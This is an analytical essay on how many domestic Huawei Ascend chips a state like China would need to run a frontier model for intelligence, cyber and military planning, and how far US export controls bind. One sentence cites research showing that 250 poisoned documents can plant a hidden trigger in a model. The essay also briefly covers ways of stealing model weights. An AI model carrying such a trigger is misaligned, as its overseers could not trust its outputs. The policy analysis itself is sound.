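# How many domestic AI chips a state needs to run a frontier model for intelligence and military work

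## The question and the background it needs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A developer trains it once, at great expense, and anyone with a copy then needs specialised chips to run it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, partly to slow the growth of China's military and intelligence capabilities. China also makes its own AI chips, but fewer than its companies want, and the best of them lag behind American designs.

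Suppose a state already has a frontier model. How many domestic chips does it need to run the model for a few high-value government tasks, and can export controls keep its supply below that number? A domestic chip here means one that a company from that state designed and that the state can get without an export licence. The tasks are intelligence triage (sorting collected material so that analysts read the part that matters), cyber operations (finding software flaws and breaking into networks) and planning support (helping military staff draft and compare options). China is the main case because the controls mainly target it and it has its own chip industry, led by Huawei.

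### What it takes to run a model

A language model consists of an architecture, which sets the sequence of calculations, and weights, the learned numbers used in them. Training sets the weights. The developer passes enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to modern AI as computing power, data and algorithms, and training draws heavily on all three. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a copy of the model works exactly as well as the original.

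Models read and write text in tokens, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Inference has two stages. In prefill the model reads the whole input at once, and in decode it writes its answer one token at a time, which is much slower per token. A request to read a long file and reply "relevant" or "not relevant" is nearly all prefill, while an hour of step-by-step reasoning about a piece of software involves a lot of decode. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the model's active parameters, the weights it uses for that token. In many recent models these are a small fraction of the total.

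The chips that do this work are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual basis for comparison, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is the most relevant Chinese chip here. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of fast memory beside the processor, holds the weights and the KV cache, which is the model's working memory for each conversation or document in progress. During decode, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from this memory, so a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory can be poor for inference.

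Frontier models are too large for one AI chip. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the storage they need in the terabytes, many times what a single chip's memory holds. A linked set of chips, called a serving group, therefore has to hold each copy of the model. The smallest usable fleet is one serving group, even for an agency with one question a day. The same group can process many requests together as a batch, and each additional request takes little extra chip time until the group nears its limit.

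Above the minimum needed to run the model at all, the number of chips scales with the number of tokens processed. If every person used the model equally, a public service with 500 million users would need about 50,000 times as many chips as an agency with 10,000 analysts. Equal use may understate the agency's needs, because an agency can leave AI agents running overnight, unattended. But even if each analyst accounted for a hundred times as many tokens as an ordinary user, the public service would need about 500 times as many chips.

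Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND's 2024 report cited an estimate that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took thousands of processor-years, and a reported cost of $78 million. It put inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. An agency of 10,000 people, each using 100,000 tokens a day (roughly the length of a novel), would need over forty years to use them up. These figures are dated, and models that reason at length or work as agents use far more tokens per task. But the gap is wide enough that a state could be well short of the chips to train a frontier model and still have plenty to run one for a single agency.

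### How a state comes to hold a model

One way is to have a national developer. China has several, and its armed forces already use their models. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the procurement documents of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A national developer needs chips for training, and for these China still relies on foreign hardware. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the model that made it well known in early 2025, and according to Bresnick, ByteDance and Alibaba train their models partly in data centres in third countries. An exception is the startup Zhipu AI, which has released a model that it trained on domestic chips.

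Chinese developers also learn from American models by distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way since at least late 2024, and say that it made their development faster and cheaper. Unlike a company that steals a model, a company that distils one gets its answers but not its weights, so it still needs chips to train its own model.

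Even a state with no AI industry can also use open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. Chinese companies now lead in open models, according to Lohn (2026), *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony given on 30 April to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that even major American companies use these models because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data in-house. An intelligence service has an even stronger reason to do so. For China, the open models come largely from its own national developers, and Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones.

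The last way is theft, which could in principle close that half-year gap. RAND counted 38 methods by which an attacker might get a developer's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world, though mostly against other kinds of target. According to RAND, a thief who had the weights would then need only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. An engineer could memorize the architecture, or the thief might be able to work it out from the weights. A state that relies on domestic chips would need slightly more, since its engineers would also have to adapt a model built for American hardware to run on Huawei's. Theft would still remove the need to train a model, the step for which China's chip shortage is most severe, but the state would need chips to run it.

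Lohn told the commission that China, whose own models are only half a year behind, had limited motives for stealing AI until recently. Lohn said this is changing because the leading models have started to give a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. The year before, the company XBow had topped a public ranking of bug hunters, finding more vulnerabilities than any human, and Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model that it was then keeping from general release. Lohn argued that China has to steal such a model to know what it can do. The developers also hold backlogs of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, which make them attractive targets regardless of what happens to the weights.

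The other motives Lohn gives are commercial and political. Stolen weights, training methods or chips would strengthen China's industry and help it undercut American markets and influence. Lohn thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies want the widest reach, with cheap models that are good enough for most purposes.

Lohn also sees reasons for Beijing to hold back. Chinese leaders may fear dependence on technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis, and they know that a model can carry its designers' views or even hidden triggers. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger. If a foreign model runs without any connection to its maker, the maker cannot switch it off remotely, but any triggers would still be in the weights. A service might reasonably trust a stolen model to find software flaws,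 where it can test each answer, well before it trusted one to help plan a war. In April 2026, Lohn called the prospect that AI in general will greatly increase China's capacity for intrusion "more hypothetical than realized".

### What the US controls cover

The US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them in 2022, closed gaps in both sets of rules in 2023, and added controls on high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Many of the rules also bind foreign firms that use American technology. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that the chip controls apply to the whole country, not just to known military organisations. Washington has since loosened some of the controls. The Congressional Research Service's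 *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) analyses a January 2026 rule under which officials review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. A separate presidential proclamation put a 25% import tariff on such chips, which must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Bresnick wrote that Beijing had not approved any H200 imports as of June 2026. Other rules have tightened, including a November 2026 rule on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

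The export controls on chipmaking tools and memory matter most for a fleet of domestic chips, because they limit how many chips China can make. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the controls on tools are the most decisive leverage the United States has, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied equipment. The controls on finished chips matter indirectly, because every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys or smuggles can free a Huawei chip for someone else.

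No export control applies specifically to model weights. A January 2025 rule would have created one, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft anyway. A Chinese ministry also has little reason to heed the department's May 2025 warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US rules. The department based that warning on its view that Huawei had developed the chips in breach of the controls.

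### Two rival claims

One view is that a state's intelligence and military work needs too few chips for export controls to prevent it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues that denying China the best chips does not deny it military AI, because advanced chips only make AI cheaper and a user of weaker chips can reach the same performance with more of them. Similarly, when the October 2022 controls came out, analysts told the South China Morning Post that they expected little immediate effect on the Chinese military. On this view, higher costs would do little to stop a government that wants a few thousand chips for its security services and will pay any price for them.

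The opposing view is that controls still weaken those uses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls were meant to slow, shrink and degrade China's progress at the frontier, not erase it, so the existence of capable Chinese models doesn't mean they failed. Bresnick makes the military case in more detail. He writes that the PLA obtains some American chips through middlemen and also adopts language models that Chinese companies trained on such chips. He grants that some applications, particularly in computer vision, may not need advanced chips, and he describes the controls as a delaying tactic. But he expects tighter limits and better enforcement to hurt the PLA, because it wants to use AI broadly, from fusing sensor data to advising commanders.

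Part of this disagreement is about training. If a state already has the weights, Bresnick's second channel no longer applies, at least until the state wants a newer model. The remaining disagreement is about the quantity of chips. A control binds on a use if the use would be larger, better or sooner without the control. Whether it binds depends on how many chips the use takes, how many the state has, and what else the state wants them for.

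No official estimate of such a fleet appears to be public, for China or any other state. The number has to be calculated from how many tokens a domestic chip can process in a day, how many tokens each task consumes, and how much of the fleet (all the chips assigned to a use, including spares) stands idle at any moment. The common unit is one Ascend 910C serving a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the open model of early 2025, at 50% utilisation, which means the chip delivers half of its possible output over a day. Larger models need a multiple of that. Comparisons between different chips use H100-equivalents, which convert them by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Engineers have published measurements of chip speed, but the workloads are much harder to estimate because intelligence services do not publish how much they read.

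## How much work one domestic chip can do

### The memory floor

The minimum number of chips in a serving group is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. All the parameters have to fit in memory, including those inactive for most tokens, because the next token may need them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each. An Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so R1 needs at least six chips.

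In practice, R1 needs eight chips. Huawei installs 910Cs in servers of eight, which have 1,024 GB between them, and the weights share that memory with the KV cache and the serving software. Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes a deployment on Huawei chips that set aside 92% of each chip's memory for the model and its cache. On one server, that would leave R1 about 270 GB for its KV cache. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses a figure of about 35 KB of cache per token for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model that compresses its cache in the same way as R1. At that rate, 270 GB holds nearly eight million tokens, or about 1,900 documents of 4,000 tokens each.

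For larger models the same sum gives these results:

| Model size | Weights at 8 bits | Fewest 910Cs that hold them | Whole servers, using 92% of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 671 billion (R1) | 671 GB | 6 | 1 (8 chips) |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 8 | 2 (16 chips) |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 40 | 6 (48 chips) |

A model of 1 trillion parameters fits on one server on paper, but with only 24 GB to spare, so it needs a second.

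Published set-up guides give chip counts close to these estimates. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a smaller model from 2026, takes up 300 GB at 8 bits, which works out to three 910Cs. The guide for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, recommends at least four. The larger V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, works out to 13. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide for the rival program vLLM, gives an example that runs the model on 32 Ascend processors. At the usual 64 GB each, these have as much memory as sixteen 910Cs.

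Engineers can also shrink the weights to 4 bits each, at which point a 5-trillion-parameter model would need at least 20 chips, or three full servers. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights for Kimi K2.6, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, a guide from the software company Alauda, gives a working 4-bit set-up on eight older Ascend chips with 32 GB each. The table uses 8 bits because Huawei's tests of R1 did. At either precision, a few dozen chips can hold even a very large model.

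### The serving equations

To serve a request, a chip has to do arithmetic and also move data between its memory and its processor. It can do the two at the same time, so Epoch AI takes whichever is slower as the time for the whole job:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

In prefill, each active parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token. The model also has to relate each token to the ones before it, a process called attention, and this adds work that grows with the length of the text:

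operations per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

Keys and values are the lists of numbers that the KV cache stores for each earlier token, and heads are the parallel units that compare tokens in each layer. For R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, the first term is 74 billion operations per token. The total arithmetic is the number of operations per token times the number of input tokens in the batch. The data to move consists of the weights, which the chips read once for the whole batch, and the new KV cache, which they write to memory.

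Epoch AI uses the example of Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters (32 billion active), running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Reading the 500 GB of weights from memory takes 0.9 milliseconds, but one read serves every prompt in the batch. With more than one prompt, arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, the stage in which the model processes its input.

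During decode, the rack must read the weights again for every new token, along with the KV cache of every request in the batch. For answers of 1,000 tokens, Epoch AI's figures come to 868 milliseconds for reading the weights, plus half a millisecond per request for reading the cache. A single user would get 1,000 tokens in about 868 milliseconds, while a hundred users would get 100,000 tokens between them in about 918. A busy chip can therefore produce almost a hundred times as much as a nearly idle one, so a service with few simultaneous requests needs more chips for the same output.

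Larger batches increase a chip's throughput only until its arithmetic capacity is fully used. In the example, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, that happens at about 870 requests, assuming the serving software uses the capacity that decode leaves idle to start processing the next prompts. Beyond that point, a larger batch only makes each user wait longer. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 requests.

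Longer inputs generally reduce the number of tokens a chip can generate per second. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With 128,000 input tokens per request, they could generate only 500 million, one-fortieth as many. Most of that drop comes from processing the longer inputs, but the chips also handle only about a third as many tokens per second when input and output are counted together.

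Speculative decoding also affects the measurements below. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. Each correct prediction saves a step. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 1.6 to 2 times for prefill and decode together.

These equations describe ideal chips, and on average they overestimated real results fivefold. Epoch AI therefore fitted three corrections to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. In the corrected equations, chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each output token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. All 111 runs used Nvidia chips, so the corrections may not hold for Huawei's.

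### Huawei's measurements

The most detailed public test of the 910C is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei, which makes the chip, and the AI company SiliconFlow. They ran R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that links 384 of these chips with very fast connections. They used 96 chips for prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 for decode, as one group.

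R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each 910C consists of two joined processors, or dies. The decode group used 320 dies so that each die needed to hold only one expert per layer. Each die then had few expert weights to read at each step and could use its memory to serve more requests.

In prefill, with prompts of 4,096 tokens, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly across the model's experts, so the measured figure is the safer baseline.

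For decode, the engineers set a limit on the time per output token and fitted as many requests into the batch as the limit allowed:

| Limit per token | Prompt and output length | Requests per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ms | 1,024 and 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 |
| 50 ms | 2,048 and 256 | 112 | 2,360 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 24 | 974 |
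| 15 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 8 | 538 |

A limit of 50 milliseconds per token gives each user about 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read but slow for an agent that has to reason at length before it acts. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens one after another needs about 83 minutes at that limit and 25 minutes at 15 milliseconds per token. Meeting the 15-millisecond limit takes 3.6 times as many chips for the same output.

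All these decode results assume that the main model accepts 70% of the draft tokens. Huawei's xDeepServe team, which runs the company's commercial service, reported a higher rate of 2,400 output tokens per second per chip in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), using 144 chips at 50 milliseconds per token. Their prompts and answers were 2,000 tokens each, and the model accepted about 90% of the drafts. Each step took about 95 milliseconds and produced an average of 1.9 tokens per request. At 70% acceptance, the same steps would have produced 1.7 tokens per request, or about 2,150 tokens per second per chip. The two papers broadly agree once the shorter texts are also taken into account.

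Neither test reproduced normal working conditions. Both used requests of uniform length, and the xDeepServe test measured decode only after all the prefill was finished. xDeepServe also describes a representative production set-up of 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode, with average inputs of 13,000 tokens and outputs of 2,100. It averaged 34.8 milliseconds per token. xDeepServe does not give the throughput of this set-up, but on the figures in the table a chip at that speed would generate between 974 and 1,943 tokens per second, and the longer inputs would reduce this. xDeepServe uses separate machines for very long inputs because some take up to half an hour to process. *ASAP* (2026), another system for the CloudMatrix384, sends any request above 32,000 tokens to dedicated chips because the ordinary ones run short of memory.

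Zuo and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100. The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode. That is somewhat better than its specifications suggest, since the paper's figures put its peak 8-bit arithmetic speed at 76% of the H100's. The comparison slightly favors Huawei because its engineers tuned their software for this one machine, while the H100 figures came from a general-purpose program.

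The results also test Epoch AI's corrections. At 74 billion operations per token, 5,655 tokens per second is about 28% of the 910C's peak arithmetic speed, or somewhat more counting attention. Using Epoch AI's 65% would have given more than twice the measured speed. But the H100 reached only 24% in the same comparison, so the gap has little to do with Huawei's chip. The two sets of figures cover different models, and the Nvidia runs that Epoch AI used are more recent. The direct measurements are the better guide for R1 on a 910C.

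At 50% utilisation, one 910C can process about 240 million input tokens a day or generate about 84 million output tokens, but not both. Each output token takes about as much chip time as three input tokens. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes 1.9 seconds of chip time, so at 50% utilisation one chip can handle about 22,000 such requests a day, or about 200 million tokens in total.

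That rate assumes the state has enough chips to form groups like Huawei's. On a single server of eight chips, R1's weights fill about two thirds of the memory, and each chip has to read far more of them at each step than in a larger group. No published test measures how much the rate falls when R1 runs on one server, but the drop could be substantial.

### What it takes to reach that speed

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had a much harder time with Huawei's chips than Huawei's own engineers, who know them best. In July 2026 Yu published an account of running two services on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, which together have as much memory as one server of 910Cs. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade twenty other models' answers to safety questions, with tens of thousands of prompts per model. The other used a version of V4-Flash that can also read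 images.

Getting them to work took twelve patches to the software that connects the serving program vLLM to Huawei's chips. Several of the bugs caused crashes, and at least one silently corrupted the image-reading model's output when the model ran in two stages on separate groups of chips. Yu switched off two features that speed up work across many chips because they broke the image-reading model, and found it safest to leave speculative decoding off too. Under sustained load, faults inside the chips crashed the service at irregular intervals, so another program had to check it every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary.

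Speed was also disappointing. The grading service's throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, total throughput fell, and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. A larger batch should have helped according to Epoch AI's equations, so the bottleneck was probably the software rather than the chips. Yu draws the same conclusion.

Both services eventually ran correctly, and the image-reading model matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests. Yu concludes that engineering work, not hardware, accounts for most of the total cost, but doesn't put a figure on that work. The study covers only one machine and one software version, Yu deliberately used features that few people had tested, and later releases have probably fixed some of the bugs. Yu acknowledges most of these limits.

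Other evidence suggests that things have improved, at least for people who follow a tested configuration. SGLang's *deepseek v4 flash* gives settings for running the same model on 910C-class hardware with speculative decoding, and its benchmark sends 160 requests at a time to eight chips, or 800 to sixteen. If all 800 requests received a token every 50 milliseconds, the settings would imply a ceiling of 1,000 tokens per second per chip, and real throughput would be lower. Much still depends on the exact software version. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* leaves on a feature that splits up long texts, while Alauda's 4-bit guide turns it off because a bug crashes long runs.

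In October 2026, Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They were looking at a newer chip for which DeepSeek's engineers had just released optimised code, so I don't think this contradicts Yu's account.

The two accounts concern different users. A company with DeepSeek's engineers can get close to Huawei's figures, but a ministry that relies on ordinary contractors may fall well short of them. At half the speed, the ministry would need twice as many chips.

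Huawei's xDeepServe paper reports that one failed chip can idle a whole decode group, and it lists faults in the chips' memory among the common problems. Huawei's early systems restarted everything after a failure, but later versions can drop the failed part and continue with fewer chips.

### The Ascend 950 and newer models

The best figures for Huawei's newer chips, the Ascend 950 series, come from live use. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, along with operating data. Each chip could read 26,030 new tokens per second at full load, and each user received about 138 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. The data are DeepSeek's own, and *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they cover only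 two hours of one day.

That is 4.6 times the input speed of a 910C with R1, and nearly all of the difference comes from the model. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion active parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. R1 uses 37 billion, 4.6 times as many as V4.1 Flash uses for input. When processing input, the 950DT therefore does no more arithmetic on the weights per second than the 910C. This comparison slightly understates the 950DT's speed, because DeepSeek's inputs averaged 98,000 tokens and attention over such long texts takes extra computation.

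The 950DT does better at writing. DeepSeek also published speed curves, and *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), gives values read from them. With 64 requests per chip, the 950DT writes about 8,400 tokens per second, 4.3 times the 910C's baseline. The smaller model accounts for a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for the chip and its software. Each user also gets a much faster answer.

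The same curves show that the gap to Nvidia depends on load. With 256 requests per chip, the 950DT writes 36% as many tokens as Nvidia's B200. With eight, the figure is 93%, because neither chip is using much of its arithmetic capacity. A lightly loaded government service would therefore lose little speed by using Huawei's chips, but at eight requests per chip it would get less than a third of the output the 950DT can deliver at 256. DeepSeek's curves also confirm that small groups of chips are less efficient, since the model ran faster per chip with its experts spread over 64 chips than over eight.

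Caching also increases how many input tokens a chip can handle. In DeepSeek's live service, 97.2% of input tokens had already been processed and were still in the cache, as happens when an agent resends its whole history at each step. Counting those tokens, each chip handled 929,600 input tokens per second. Caching doesn't help a service that processes each document only once.

The 950 series is harder to use as a unit of measurement than the 910C. Shan and Patel found that it comes in many versions, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the chips and memory stacks Huawei makes meet the full specification.

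An independent estimate gives a rough check on the 910C baseline. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) models a fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips and concludes that it could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion input and output tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 190 to 300 million per chip. The R1 baseline gives about 200 million for requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. V4-Pro is the larger model, so the baseline looks cautious if anything, though Cunningham's mix of requests and chips may well differ.

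### Scaling to larger models

R1 is nearly two years old, and a state would want a better model. The simplest way to adjust the baseline is to scale it by the amount of arithmetic each token requires. If a model has twice as many active parameters, a chip can process about half as many tokens.

Developers of the leading American models don't publish their sizes. In an earlier essay on how many "digital workers" AI companies could run, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, or 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Against R1's 74 billion, this gives a factor of about 1.4 to 8. Chinese developers do publish their figures, which allow a more exact comparison:

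| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token | Chips needed relative to R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 74 billion | 1 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion | 96 billion | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 98 billion | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 208 billion | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 50–300 billion | 100–600 billion | 1.4–8 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to Cunningham, and Western commentators have described it as a frontier-class model.

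The size of a more recent American model, GPT-5.5, can be roughly estimated from its price. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. It guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit, while Kimi's developer sold close to cost. On those assumptions, GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much to run. If running cost is proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 has about 120 billion, which gives a factor of about 3.2 relative to R1. This estimate rests on several guesses, but it is close to the factor for Kimi K3. For a frontier model of 2026, 3 is a reasonable central value and 8 a cautious upper figure, though the largest models could exceed 8.

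A test on Nvidia hardware suggests that scaling by active parameters gives roughly the right answer. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 4,670 output tokens per second, at 27 milliseconds per token, from a server of eight H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. That is about 580 per chip. Huawei's figure for R1 on a 910C, 974 tokens per second at 25 milliseconds per token, scales to 735 for V4‑Pro. The chips differ, and LMSYS used a much smaller group of them, so a gap of this size is unsurprising.

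Arithmetic per token is a weaker guide to the number of chips needed for long texts, where attention and the KV cache matter more. NVIDIA states that DeepSeek's V4 models need 73% fewer operations per token and 90% less cache than its previous model, V3.2. Since V4-Pro has more active parameters than R1, a saving of that size must come mainly from attention that takes less computation over long inputs. A new model can therefore need fewer chips for long texts than its size suggests.

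With the central factor of 3, one 910C at 50% utilisation reads about 80 million tokens a day or writes about 28 million. With a factor of 8, it reads about 30 million or writes about 10 million.

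## From daily workload to installed chips

### The fleet formula

The number of chips a task needs depends on how much chip time it uses in a day and how much of the day each chip spends working:

chips = (daily input tokens ÷ prefill rate + daily output tokens ÷ decode rate) ÷ (86,400 × utilisation) + spares

Input tokens are everything the model reads, including its instructions and, for an agent, the history resent at every step. Output tokens are everything it writes, including hidden reasoning. The prefill rate is the number of tokens a chip reads per second, and the decode rate is the number it writes per second. Huawei's tests of R1 on a 910C measured 5,655 and 1,943. A day has 86,400 seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's possible output that it delivers over the day, and spares are extra chips that cover for broken or unusable ones. A larger model multiplies the result by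 a factor for its size, such as 3 for a typical frontier model of 2026.

An agency of 10,000 people who each use 100,000 tokens a day uses 1 billion tokens a day in total. If eight ninths of those are input, processing them takes about 157,000 seconds of chip time and generating the rest takes about 57,000. At 50% utilisation each chip works 43,200 seconds a day, so the agency needs five chips plus spares. But R1 needs the memory of an eight-chip server, so the agency would have to install at least eight. Each separate network needs at least one such serving group, even if the formula gives fewer chips.

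### What one chip yields in a day

With eight input tokens per output token, each output token takes 8 ÷ 5,655 + 1 ÷ 1,943 seconds of chip time, or 1.93 milliseconds. A chip at 50% utilisation then writes about 22 million tokens a day and reads about 180 million. Other workloads give different rates:

| Input tokens per output token | Conditions | Chip time per output token | Output tokens per chip per day |
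| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50 ms per token | 1.9 ms | 22 million |
| 8 | 15 ms per token | 3.3 ms | 13 million |
| 25 | 50 ms per token | 4.9 ms | 8.8 million |
| 25 | 50 ms per token, 90% of input cached | 2.5 ms | 18 million |

Huawei's projected prefill rate of 6,688 would give slightly better results. At a ratio of eight, they would be 1.7 milliseconds and 25 million output tokens a day, and at a ratio of 25, output would be 10 million tokens a day.

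Both ratios come from commercial use. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average request in that data has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, which Epoch AI rounds up to 8,000 and 1,000. For coding agents, it puts the average input at around 25,000 tokens.

The 25-to-1 figure is probably too high for requests that long, because Huawei measured its rates on prompts of about 4,000 tokens and attention takes more work as the text grows. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia chips, which include that extra work, fall by a factor of 3.3 between the two kinds of request, while output in the table falls by a factor of only 2.5. If the 910C behaved like the Nvidia chips, it would write just under 7 million tokens a day.

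Faster answers require fewer extra chips than an estimate from the decode tests alone would indicate. Cutting the time per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds reduces decode output by a factor of 3.6, but reading the input takes as long as before. At eight input tokens per output token, the fleet has to grow by about 70%.

Reusing cached input can roughly double a chip's daily output at the 25-to-1 ratio. Zuo and colleagues found that prefill ran 2.28 times as fast when 90% of the input was already cached, which implies that each cached token still took about 38% as much time as a new one. Huawei's system kept the cache in the memory of its ordinary processors, and the AI chips had to fetch it from there. The saving in chip time is realistic for agents, since Epoch AI assumes that 80% of a coding agent's input is cached.

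DeepSeek's own service offers a check on the formula. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025. The company's V3 and R1 models read 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and wrote 168 billion. If cached tokens are assumed to take no chip time, the formula gives 1,545 fully busy 910Cs for this work. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s, Nvidia chips that run these models at roughly the same speed as the 910C. The agreement is good, considering that DeepSeek's chips were serving real users and the 910C rates come from controlled tests.

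### Running chips and installed chips

Demand also varies with the time of day, so a fleet sized for the peak is partly idle at other times. DeepSeek's figures put its service's peak use at 2,224 chips, and a fixed fleet of that size would have had at most 82% of its chips in use on average. DeepSeek avoids much of this waste by moving chips to research and training at night, but an isolated government site may have no other work to give them.

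The most relevant published estimate of utilisation is 40 to 70% for deployed inference chips, with 55% as the central value. It comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The article attributes idle time to quiet nights, spare capacity for sudden spikes, waiting for memory and gaps between requests. The evidence is thin, because the author credits "various conversations and the common wisdom of the utilization discourse" and asks for more research. The allowance for memory waits is also unnecessary here, because Huawei's measured speeds already include them.

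The 50% utilisation used here is therefore a planning assumption. At the eight-to-one ratio, a chip would generate 18 million tokens a day at 40% utilisation and 31 million at 70%. DeepSeek's figures for one day suggest that a large, busy service can reach the top of this range, because 2,224 Ascend 910Cs would have run at about 69% utilisation to do the same work.

ChinaTalk uses a much lower rate, 10 to 30%, for all the AI chips China has bought, to account for chips in transit, new clusters still starting up, training clusters between runs, and reserves. The article describes this rate as the share of chips active at a given moment, but applies it to a total that already includes idle inference chips, so it counts some idle time twice. The rate also reflects how quickly China is buying chips. An agency with a finished fleet would have few chips in transit, but one still building its fleet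 might have to order many more than it can use that year.

Crises are harder to plan for than daily peaks. With DeepSeek's daily pattern, a fleet that averages 50% utilisation reaches about 61% at the busiest time of day. At that hour, it could handle about 60% more than its usual load without slowing down. To handle a crisis that tripled demand, the agency would have to delay some work, borrow chips from other users or keep a larger reserve. Commercial providers have the same problem, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

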